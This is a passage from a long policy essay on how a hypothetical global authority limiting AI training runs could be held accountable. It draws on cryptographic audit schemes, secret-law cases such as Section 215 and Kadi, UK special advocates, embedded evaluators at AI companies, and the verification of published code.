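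SAMPL addresses this by placing an independent auditor between the police and the company. Every message passes through the auditor, who checks that it stays within the order before forwarding it. The auditor doesn't see the target's emails or real identity. Panwar and colleagues suggest using an existing watchdog, such as the inspector general. The auditor would catch a company that sent too much through the official channel, but couldn't stop anyone from sharing information outside it, such as by telephone.

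An auditor with access to sensitive information becomes another party that can misuse it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the recursive oversight problem and suggests that cryptography can reduce it by letting auditors run agreed tests on data they never see. This would limit what the auditor can leak or exploit, but it couldn't make the auditor independent.

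AUDIT relies on American judges and police belonging to different institutions, a separation that a global enforcer might lack. When a judge posts a commitment to an order, it limits what the police can do. If the same officials approve a shutdown and carry it out, they can post a commitment to whatever order suits them and then prove that they followed it. A court outside the enforcer would have to post the approval for each shutdown before it began.

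### Rules that stay secret

AUDIT keeps cases secret but relies on the public knowing the law. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, ask whether an agency could prove that it obeyed secret rules. Under their scheme, officials post sealed records that they can't backdate, then prove to the public that the records comply with the rules without revealing either. In one version, an agency can be made to pay a fee for breaking a rule while the record of the violation stays private.

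The public gains procedural regularity without seeing the rules, as long as officials have to prove every decision against one commitment made in advance.

Economists have reached a similar idea by studying "mechanisms", which are sets of rules that turn people's choices into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a sale. The designer usually has to publish the rules, or nobody would believe that she will keep to them. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how she can bind herself to rules that she never reveals. She first publishes a commitment to the rules and a proof that they have some promised property, for example that nobody can gain by lying. After the participants make their choices, she announces the outcome with a proof that the hidden rules produced it.

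The traditional alternative is to trust a go-between, who may leak the secret. Canetti and colleagues give the example of Goethe, who wanted his publisher to make an offer for a new poem without knowing the lowest price Goethe would accept. He left the price with his lawyer, but the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount.

The training-run authority could use this method for its secret setting. In January it would prove that the hidden number lies between 1.00 × 10^27 and 1.20 × 10^27, so every company would know it is safe below the public limit. No lawyer or inspector outside the authority would need to know the number.

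The proofs are secure only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and the prover's computing power is limited. Designers can choose numbers large enough that even an enforcer that commandeered all the world's computers could not fake a proof.

The decisions also reveal information about the secret setting. In an auction run this way, a buyer whose bid fails learns that the hidden price was higher. Similarly, a company whose run of 1.04 × 10^27 draws no response learns that the setting is at least that high, and companies could pool what they learn. The authority would therefore need to replace the setting from time to time.

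### Blocklists and warheads

A secret list is harder to defend than a secret number because anything could be on it. In 2021 Apple proposed checking customers' photos for known images of child sexual abuse, using a list of image fingerprints that customers couldn't read. Many people criticized systems like this as a threat to security, privacy and free expression. One fear is that someone might secretly add political images to the list.

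*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three ways for the public to check a system that compares users' images with a secret list of prohibited ones. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, the operator can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it, and users eventually learn of any false match involving their own content.

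All three would be useful if the authority kept a secret list of software that it treats as a sign of a prohibited run. Independent engineers might approve this list, as child protection groups approve the other one. A protest movement could ask for proof that the list doesn't include the software behind its website. The owner of a data centre flagged by mistake would learn that it had been flagged, even if the authority took no action against her.

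The authority couldn't answer every such request, however, because an evader could ask about his own software. Someone would have to decide which requests to answer, and Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve whether to trust the list.

Proofs can also cover physical objects. Bamberger and colleagues cite a 2014 proposal by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston for verifying nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to know whether an object a country plans to dismantle is a real warhead, but the country won't let her learn how its warheads work. The proposal is to compare the object with a reference warhead.

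An example with marbles shows the logic. The host has two closed cups and claims that they contain the same number of marbles. He fills two bags, each with the number of marbles needed to bring a cup to 100, and the inspector chooses which bag to empty into which cup. If his claim is true, both cups will then contain 100 marbles whichever way she pairs them, and she learns nothing about the original number. If the cups differ, he can fill each bag to suit a different cup, but she will pair them wrongly half the time. After 20 rounds with new bags, his chance of going undetected is about one in a million. The warhead proposal uses neutron counts instead of marbles.

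The inspector still needs a reason to believe that the reference object is a genuine warhead, because if it is a dummy, a second dummy will match it.

### Proofs about AI computations

The authority might want the same kind of proof from the companies it regulates. If a company could prove that its training run stayed below 10^27 operations without revealing its data or weights, inspectors would need less access to its data centres, and officials who wanted to harass a critic would have fewer excuses to enter. Bluemke and colleagues describe a related use, in which an operator proves that its answers come from the AI model that auditors examined.

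Cost is a much greater obstacle here than in AUDIT. AUDIT's largest proof involved hashing two messages of about 1,200 bytes each. An ordinary computer can do that in roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second, but the proof took a couple of minutes, around ten million times as long. Even if better methods reduced the overhead to a factor of 1,000, a proof covering an entire run of 10^27 operations would still cost between $280 billion and $2.8 trillion at the rental prices used earlier.

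AI models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and a verifier can check a multiplication without repeating it. Multiplying two grids with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns by the ordinary method takes 10^12 multiplications of individual numbers. To check the answer, the verifier can multiply a random column of 10,000 numbers by the two original grids in turn, multiply the same column by the claimed answer, and see whether the results agree. This takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, about three thousand times fewer, and a wrong answer is unlikely to pass many such checks. Designers of proofs can build on this shortcut, though it doesn't hide anything by itself.

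A company could also prove only parts of the run. It could commit to its weights at 1,000 points during training and let inspectors choose a few of the stretches between those points at random for it to prove. If a tenth of the stretches were false, 30 random checks would miss all of them about 4 per cent of the time. But no proof about one run would show that the company didn't have another run somewhere else.

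The authority's own decisions take much less computation to prove. Comparing a measurement with a secret setting is a tiny calculation, and a simple program that flags unusual electricity use requires little more. If the authority relied on a large AI model to choose its targets, the computation needed to prove each choice would grow with the size of the model.

### Obeying an unacceptable rule

Suppose the authority's secret rule is to close any data centre that hosts the website of a certain protest movement. It commits to the rule in advance, applies it to everyone, and publishes a valid proof with every closure. The public is worse off than it would be without the proofs, because officials can cite them as evidence of their good conduct.

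Goldwasser and Park seem well aware of the problem. They begin with a passage from Kafka about a people whose nobles keep the laws secret. The people are already convinced that the nobles administer the laws scrupulously, which is about as much as they could learn from a proof of compliance. They still find it "an extremely painful thing" to live under laws they don't know.

The best reply is that the authority can prove things about the rule as well as its decisions. Bamberger and colleagues suggest a way to do this for the American tax office, which keeps its method of choosing whom to audit secret so that taxpayers can't game it. A review board would publish a process for certifying such methods. The process could restrict the words that may trigger an audit, or test the method for bias on a sample of cases. Each audit would come with a proof that a certified method had selected it. The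 public could read and debate the standards the method had to meet, while the method itself stayed secret.

How much this helps depends on the standards. Testing on sample cases is fairly weak. If a hidden clause affects only one site in 10,000, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen sites will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A clause written to catch a single critic is this sort of clause. Proving something about the structure of the rule is much better. For example, the authority could prove that its rule considers only the measured size of a run. A clause about protest websites would then be impossible, because the program would never receive information about what a site hosts.

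But once the authority proves that a rule depends only on the size of a run, the one secret left is the size at which inspectors act. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, that number would have been the secret from the start. The more the authority proves about a secret rule, the closer the rule comes to a public one with a replaceable key. If officials say they can't prove any such property without helping evaders, outsiders know only that the rule is consistent, and have no more reason than before to think it acceptable.

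Proofs also require statements that are agreed in advance and that a program can evaluate, so they can't cover an official's judgement that an informant was credible. If a closure depends on an informant's word, the authority could prove that the report existed on a certain date and that the required officials signed the order. Someone would have to read the file to judge whether the officials should have believed her.

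## Secret law, classified evidence and cleared overseers

Governments usually rely on a cleared overseer, a person outside the enforcer who may see classified material and judges it on the public's behalf. Judges approve American surveillance orders in secret, British barristers argue about evidence their clients can't see, and a United Nations official reviews sanctions against suspected terrorists. In 2026 two AI companies began letting outside researchers do something similar. Whether such overseers are needed depends on the kind of secret.

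### The rule, the evidence and the method

Suppose the training-run authority closes a data centre with an order of three sentences. The first sets out a rule that training runs on linked sites count as one run. The second records that an employee saw such a run in March. The third explains how a new way of analysing electricity use confirmed her report. Officials classify the whole order, although they have a different reason for hiding each sentence.

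Secrecy protects the employee from reprisals and keeps evaders from working around the method, but neither reason justifies keeping the first sentence secret. Secret law means binding rules, or binding interpretations of rules, that the people subject to them cannot read. The best argument for it is that publishing a rule can reveal a method. If a court allows spies to collect a certain kind of record, anyone who reads the decision will know that the spies want those records and can probably get them.

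But officials can usually state a rule without describing the method. Woods (2018) concludes in *The Transparency Tax* that the public can demand full openness about what the law requires without much of the harm that openness usually causes. The authority could publish its first sentence the same day and keep the other two secret.

### The secret reading of Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order companies to hand over "tangible things" for terrorism investigations. The section was public, but in May 2006 the court secretly accepted that the records of practically all phone calls in the United States could be relevant to these investigations, because investigators might find a terrorist's calls among them. Phone companies then gave the National Security Agency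 (NSA) the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls every day.

Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry if they knew how the government interpreted the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules prevented them from saying what the interpretation was. The public found out in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a leaked court order for the bulk collection of phone records. By then 14 judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the programme, more than 30 times in all, but the court did not write an opinion explaining why Section 215 of the act allowed it until that August. In May 2015 a federal appeal court in New York ruled that the section did not allow the programme, and Congress voted to end it the following month.

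The secret interpretation was not absurd, since a lower court in New York had upheld the programme after hearing arguments in public. But the surveillance court had heard only from the government's lawyers, and phone customers couldn't challenge a ruling they didn't know about. The published law also misled people, because someone who read Section 215 carefully in 2010 would not have learned that the NSA was collecting her call records.

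### Deep and shallow secrets

The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, classifies secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow if members of the public know what kind of information they are missing. Most secrets lie between the two. The senators' warning made the secret reading of Section 215 a little shallower.

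The difference matters in practice because people can only ask for a document if they suspect it exists. Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010) makes this point about freedom of information requests, and describes Pozen's remedy as general rather than specific disclosure. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes a similar principle, that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law.

The training-run authority could publish an index of its secret rules. An entry might read "Secret rule 14, on measuring training runs, adopted 3 March, due for release in two years", and be published with a commitment that fixes the rule's text. Outsiders could then ask why a rule about measurement has to be secret, and notice if the number of secret rules rose from 14 to 60. The index would also make clear what a proof of compliance with a secret rule leaves unexplained.

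A shallow secret, one whose existence is known but whose contents are not, can still do harm. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. The owner of a closed data centre may know that the authority has a sealed file about her and still be unable to answer it, so somebody else has to read the file.

### What overseers may see, tell and stop

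Existing overseers differ a good deal in their powers.

| Overseer | Who appoints them | What they see | Whom they may tell | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court judges | The Chief Justice | The government's application, and answers to their questions | The public, after officials have reviewed the opinion for secrets | A surveillance order, before it starts |
| The court's outside advisers | The court | Material that the court considers relevant | The court | Nothing |
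| UK special advocates | The government's senior law officer | The secret evidence in one case | The judge | Nothing |
| UN Ombudsperson | The UN Secretary-General | Whatever states agree to share | The sanctions committee | A sanctions listing, unless the committee or the Security Council overrules her |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The President, with the Senate's consent | Records of counter-terrorism programmes | The President, Congress and the public | Nothing |

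Only the surveillance court's judges have to agree before the government acts. The others can argue, recommend or complain, but they have influence only if someone with power listens.

### Eleven refusals in 33,900 applications

The surveillance court has eleven judges, who serve for up to seven years and already have lifetime posts in ordinary federal courts. Government lawyers submit an application and the court's own legal staff question them about it. A judge then approves, changes or refuses it. The target doesn't know about the case and has no lawyer there.

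From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03 per cent. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that the figure left out changes made before the final application. He had counted these changes over a three-month period and found that 24.4 per cent of cases had changed substantially after the court intervened. Later official statistics include such changes. In 2017 the court granted 1,147 of 1,614 applications unchanged, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 in full.

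Neither set of figures can show whether the judges catch bad applications. Suppose two overseers each consider 10,000 shutdown orders. One is good at her job and works with careful officials, while the other is bad at it and works with careless ones.

| | Careful officials, good overseer | Careless officials, bad overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified applications | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share the overseer catches | 90% | 1% |
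| Applications refused | 9 | 10 |
| Unjustified orders approved | 1 | 990 |

Both approve about 99.9 per cent of applications. A high rate of changes is just as ambiguous, since judges might be correcting serious faults or minor ones.

Someone could tell the two overseers apart by rechecking a random sample of approved orders against the full files. In a sample of 29 orders, the chance of finding at least one unjustified order would be about 95 per cent for the bad overseer and 0.3 per cent for the good one.

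The US Justice Department's inspector general did something like this in 2020. He had already found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four court-approved applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. He then chose 29 other applications to check against the FBI's supporting files. The FBI couldn't produce the file for four of them, and he found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all of the other 25. The Justice Department replied that nearly all of these errors were too minor to matter. The judges could not have found most of them because they saw only the applications, not the files.

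The court had allowed the NSA to search the phone records only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA was checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The government's earlier reports to the court had described the list inaccurately. Walton restricted the programme for several months, but he learned of the violation only because government lawyers reported it.

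Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside legal and technical advisers who can argue against the government in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. They have made some difference. American agencies use Section 702, a different surveillance law, to check people who want to enter the country. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) says that sharing Americans' names during these checks was limited after an adviser warned the court about the risk, though it suggests that the limits may go too far. The 2015 law gave advisers no right of appeal, so an adviser can do little if the judge rejects such a warning in secret.

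### British special advocates

A special advocate represents one person's interests instead of the public's. Britain introduced the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised a system in which officials could deport people as threats to national security without any court seeing the evidence. It works as follows:

1. The government gives the suspect an open statement of its case and gives the court the secret evidence, called closed material.
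2. The government's law officer appoints a barrister with security clearance, who can talk freely to the suspect until she reads the closed material.
3. After reading it, she may not discuss the case with him without the court's permission, and the government can object.
4. In a closed hearing, she argues that the government should disclose more, questions its witnesses and challenges its evidence.
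5. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the suspect never sees.

The third step causes the most trouble. If the closed material places the suspect at a meeting in Leeds on 4 May, the advocate can't ask him where he was that day, even though he may have been in hospital. Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that these procedures were inherently unfair.

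### The gist of the case

In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights set a limit on such procedures in the cases of men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. Some of the men knew that the government accused them of buying particular equipment and meeting named suspects at specific times and places, and the court thought this was enough information for them to defend themselves. Others knew they were accused of raising money for terrorism, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was secret. A special advocate couldn't make up for this because the men had no way of telling her what was wrong with the accusation.

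Later that year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects without a trial. The government had to tell each suspect enough to let him give his advocate useful instructions, however strong the secret evidence was. Lawyers call this minimum the gist. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the European judgment bound him, and he feared it might destroy the control order system. The government revoked some orders rather than disclose more. British judges have since held that a gist is unnecessary in some kinds of cases, such as an employee's claim over a lost security clearance.

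The training-run authority's gist would have to be specific enough for the owner to answer. If it says only "You conducted a prohibited run", she has nothing to respond to. If it says "You trained a model above 10^27 operations between 3 and 19 March, using the chips in your north building", she can reply that the building had no power on those dates.

Sometimes even the gist of an accusation would identify an informant. If only three employees knew about the run, a precise accusation may be enough to expose the one who talked. A court could insist that the authority disclose the gist or drop the case, as in Britain, but dropping it would be dangerous if the run really were catastrophic. The authority could often avoid this choice by using the tip only to justify an inspection. It could then base its case on the chips and records the inspectors saw, and if they found nothing, it would have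 little reason to close the site. It might also need the power to close a site for, say, two weeks on secret evidence alone, after which it would have to give the owner a gist or let her reopen.

### Kadi and the United Nations

The closest test of a world body's use of secret evidence began in October 2001, when a committee of the UN Security Council put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. All UN members had to freeze his assets. The committee didn't give him the evidence or a hearing, and no court could review its decision.

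Kadi sued the European Union, which had frozen his assets on the committee's instructions. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had given him no chance to answer the case against him. The court gave the EU three months to fix this. Officials sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons and kept the freeze in place. He sued again and won in 2010. The highest court dismissed the appeals in 2013 and held that judges must check whether enough evidence supports at least one of the stated reasons. If officials refuse to produce the evidence, the judges must decide without it. The court found one of the reasons against Kadi too vague and the others unsupported.

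The court never claimed power over the Security Council. Kadi could win only because the committee relied on the EU to freeze his money. The training-run authority might similarly depend on local power companies, and a court could tell them to ignore an order if the court hadn't seen the evidence for it. If the authority had its own inspectors and equipment, a court couldn't block its orders this way.

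In 2009, while Kadi's cases were going on, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list, largely in response to challenges like his. The first was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. When a person on the list requests removal, the Ombudsperson gathers information from states, discusses the case with that person, and writes a report for the committee. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all the committee's members vote against it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

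Under this rule, a name comes off the list if the committee does nothing. One member could previously keep a name on the list by refusing to agree to its removal, but after the change a single member could only refer the question to the Security Council. Well over half of the office's completed requests have led to removal, and the committee had not overruled any of Prost's recommendations by the time she left in 2015. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after she considered his case.

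The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now, so these removals don't all prove earlier mistakes. A man who left al-Qaeda years ago can succeed even if the original listing was right. The people who apply may also be the ones with the strongest cases. Outsiders can't check her reasoning because her full reports are confidential, and she can't make states hand over secret evidence. One of her successors, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 and complained that the terms of the post didn't protect its independence.

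### The privacy board after January 2025

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, who are supposed to come from both main parties and serve six-year terms. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The members could read classified files and publish their conclusions, but the programme was already public by then.

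In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. Two of those dismissed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Walton, who had once presided over the surveillance court, ruled for them that May, but an appeal court suspended his ruling. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, notes that Trump gave no cause for the dismissals and that the case could affect other agencies. Their lawyer argued the case before a federal appeal court on 17 November 2026. According to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, he pointed out that Congress had moved the board out of the President's office and deleted a key clause from its founding law.

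The board's staff kept working and in April 2026 published a long report on Section 702, shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewing it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's account of the report, FBI searches for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 per cent of searches followed the latest rules. If that rate applied to all 7,400, about 111 broke the rules.

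The totals also depend on what counts as a search. FBI agents had a menu that let them narrow their results to particular people, some of whom might be Americans. Officials didn't originally count this as a separate search, but the Justice Department decided they should. Someone who read only the annual totals wouldn't have known to ask about the menu.

The dismissals didn't end the board's publications, but they removed the people with the authority to speak for it. A global enforcer that could dismiss its overseers could do the same, and there would be no foreign watchdog to take over the work. The surveillance court's judges are better protected because they have lifetime posts elsewhere. The enforcer's overseers could likewise come from national courts that continue to employ them, with different countries choosing them in different years.

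### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised outsiders "employee-like access". Both companies share a global enforcer's problem of how to let someone check secret evidence for the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or has commercial value. Evaluators would see this material and report their conclusions.

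Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two firms have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

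In October Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much deeper access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*; Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

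| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Limited to agreed questions and materials | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
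| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How the limits affected their work | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

None of these groups announced any power to stop a training run or a release. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and critics said much the same of the whole OpenAI programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.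 OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Interviews matter because employees can tell an evaluator which files to ask for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

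Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

The best evidence so far of what evaluators can achieve comes from a project at Anthropic that began before the September pledge. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't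 discuss. In Pozen's terms, this disclosure turned a deep secret into a shallow one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a method, but outsiders can't assess it without seeing the evidence.

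METR found a more specific discrepancy between the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report, which no outsider with only the public version could have found. The public version, from August 2026, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and describing a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

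### Capture, silence and delayed publication

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, which can send them in without the bank's consent. An evaluator who depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if she takes no money from it. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot but hopes to return for a fuller assessment in 2027.

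The same pressure could affect a cleared overseer at the training-run authority. She would meet the same officials every week, hear their accounts of threats the public never learns about, and might begin to see every critic as naive. She would also know that officials could answer her questions more slowly if she complained too often. A right to take files at random and question staff without their managers present would make her less dependent on what officials chose to show her. Fixed terms and outside funding would help prevent capture, though sharing secrets with officials for a long time might still change her views.

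Honest overseers can also be unable to tell the public what they know. Required summaries partly address this. Since 2015, the US government has had to review significant surveillance court opinions for release and, if it withholds one completely, publish a summary of its legal importance. The authority's overseers should write such summaries themselves, or at least be free to say publicly that the authority's version is misleading.

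Delayed publication lets everyone else check the overseers later. Under a 2009 US executive order, most classified records of permanent value are automatically declassified after 25 years, with exceptions that include the names of informants. This helps historians more than the owner of a data centre that was shut down, because by then her chips would be worthless and the officials would have retired.

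The authority could publish much sooner if it set a separate delay for each kind of secret. It could publish rules at once, inspection schedules after a month and detection methods when it replaces them. Informants' names might have to stay secret for their lifetimes, but the rest of a case file could come out after a few years. Release should be the default, and only an independent court should be able to postpone it, case by case. Otherwise officials could release the files that make them look good and keep extending the secrecy of the rest.

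The body under review can also misuse a delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but without a deadline the company could suppress a finding by never finishing the repair. With a 90-day limit, engineers would have time to work and the evaluator would still know when she may publish.

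If secret interpretations of the law had become public automatically after three years, Americans would have learned about the 2006 ruling on Section 215 in 2009, four years before the leak. Phone customers could have challenged it then, and the two senators would have been free to explain their concerns.

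## Publishing source code and proving that it is the code in use

Some of the training-run authority's rules would be written as software. A program might add up the computing done at linked sites, compare the total with the limit and list the sites to inspect. If the authority published the source code, outsiders could read these rules without a security clearance.

The owner of a closed data centre would need to know what the published code does, whether the program on the authority's computers was built from it, and whether that program controls what inspectors do. Even faultless published code doesn't help her if the authority runs a different program or officials ignore the program. These problems arise even with ordinary software, whose instructions people write and can read. Trained AI models are harder to check because they have no such instructions.

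### Reading the code

A reader of a program's source code can find out what information the program takes in and where it treats cases differently. If the authority's code had a special rule for one registered site, a careful reader would probably notice it. But programs also rely on other software, and Kroll and colleagues point out that the same line of code can have a very different effect when one piece of that software changes version.

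People who read published code can also miss flaws in it. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption code that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. A common programming error had caused it, but an open-source review and the best commercial tools for finding such errors had missed it, and it had gone unnoticed for about two years. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* notes that everyone agreed on what the code should do, and that many businesses had good reason to make sure it worked. The authority's code might attract fewer readers, and some officials might prefer that those readers miss its flaws.

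Heartbleed was an accident, and a flaw hidden on purpose can be harder to find. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks harmless to other programmers but misbehaves, for instance by miscounting votes. In 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments used to protect their networks. According to Kroll and colleagues, the firewalls had contained back doors for years, although experts had reviewed the products closely. Publishing code makes crude cheating risky, but a clean review is only moderate evidence that the code contains no deliberate flaws.

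### Testing it

Testers run a program and watch what it does. If the authority's program considers ten facts about each site, and each fact can have 100 values, there are 10^20 possible cases. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years.

If testers can read the code and see that the program checks only the size of a run against the limit and whether there is a licence, they can ignore the other eight facts. A few tests on either side of the limit, with and without a licence, then cover every case.

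Tests are less useful if the program can recognise them. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them so that the cars would pass. The cheating became known only after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

It is mathematically impossible to build a checker that can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it will ever order a shutdown. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on a copy of itself and then does the opposite of the answer. The checker would be wrong in both cases, because the program would never order a shutdown if the answer were yes and would order one if the answer were no.

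Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

But the theorem rules out only a method that gives a correct yes or no for every program, including those written to defeat it. People can still check particular programs with a checker that may answer "don't know", and the founders could forbid the authority to use any program that gets this answer. Programmers would then have to write code that is easy to check. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that observers can be certain a system has some property only if its designers built it to guarantee that property.

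Here is a very small program of this kind:

```
if size > limit and there is no licence:
    send inspectors
otherwise:
    do nothing
```

Only the second line sends inspectors, and the computer reaches that line only if the run is above the limit. A reader can therefore tell, without running a test, that the program will never send inspectors because of a run at or below the limit.

Formal verification extends this reasoning to larger programs. Engineers write an exact specification of what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. The aviation industry has used such techniques to make sure guidance software doesn't crash. Some programming languages make the Heartbleed error impossible. In May 2026 Apple published a blueprint for formally verifying corecrypto, its encryption software.

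Such proofs take a lot of work. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years. The authority could do this for the short program that decides when to send inspectors, but probably not for all the software on its computers.

A proof also covers only what the specification states. The argument about the small program holds for any value of "limit", so if the program reads the limit from a settings file, an official could change it from 10^27 to 10^26 without invalidating the proof. The specification should therefore state the number, and the authority would have to publish its settings along with its code.

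### From source code to running program

Before a computer runs source code, a program called a compiler usually translates it into a binary, a long series of machine instructions that few people can read. Officials could publish source code and run a binary made from different code. As Kroll and colleagues observe, it is very hard to tell which software a computer is running.

The step that translates source code into a working program is a weak point. In 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network management software while the company's computers were building it. The programmers' source files stayed clean, but up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised software.

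Reproducible builds are the usual way to check that a binary matches its published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical binary. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a compiler inserting the current time, so developers must first remove these differences. A university could then compile the authority's source code, hash the result and compare that hash with the hash of the authority's binary. If ten groups in different countries all find that the hashes match, the binary almost certainly matches the source, unless something is wrong with a tool that all ten used.

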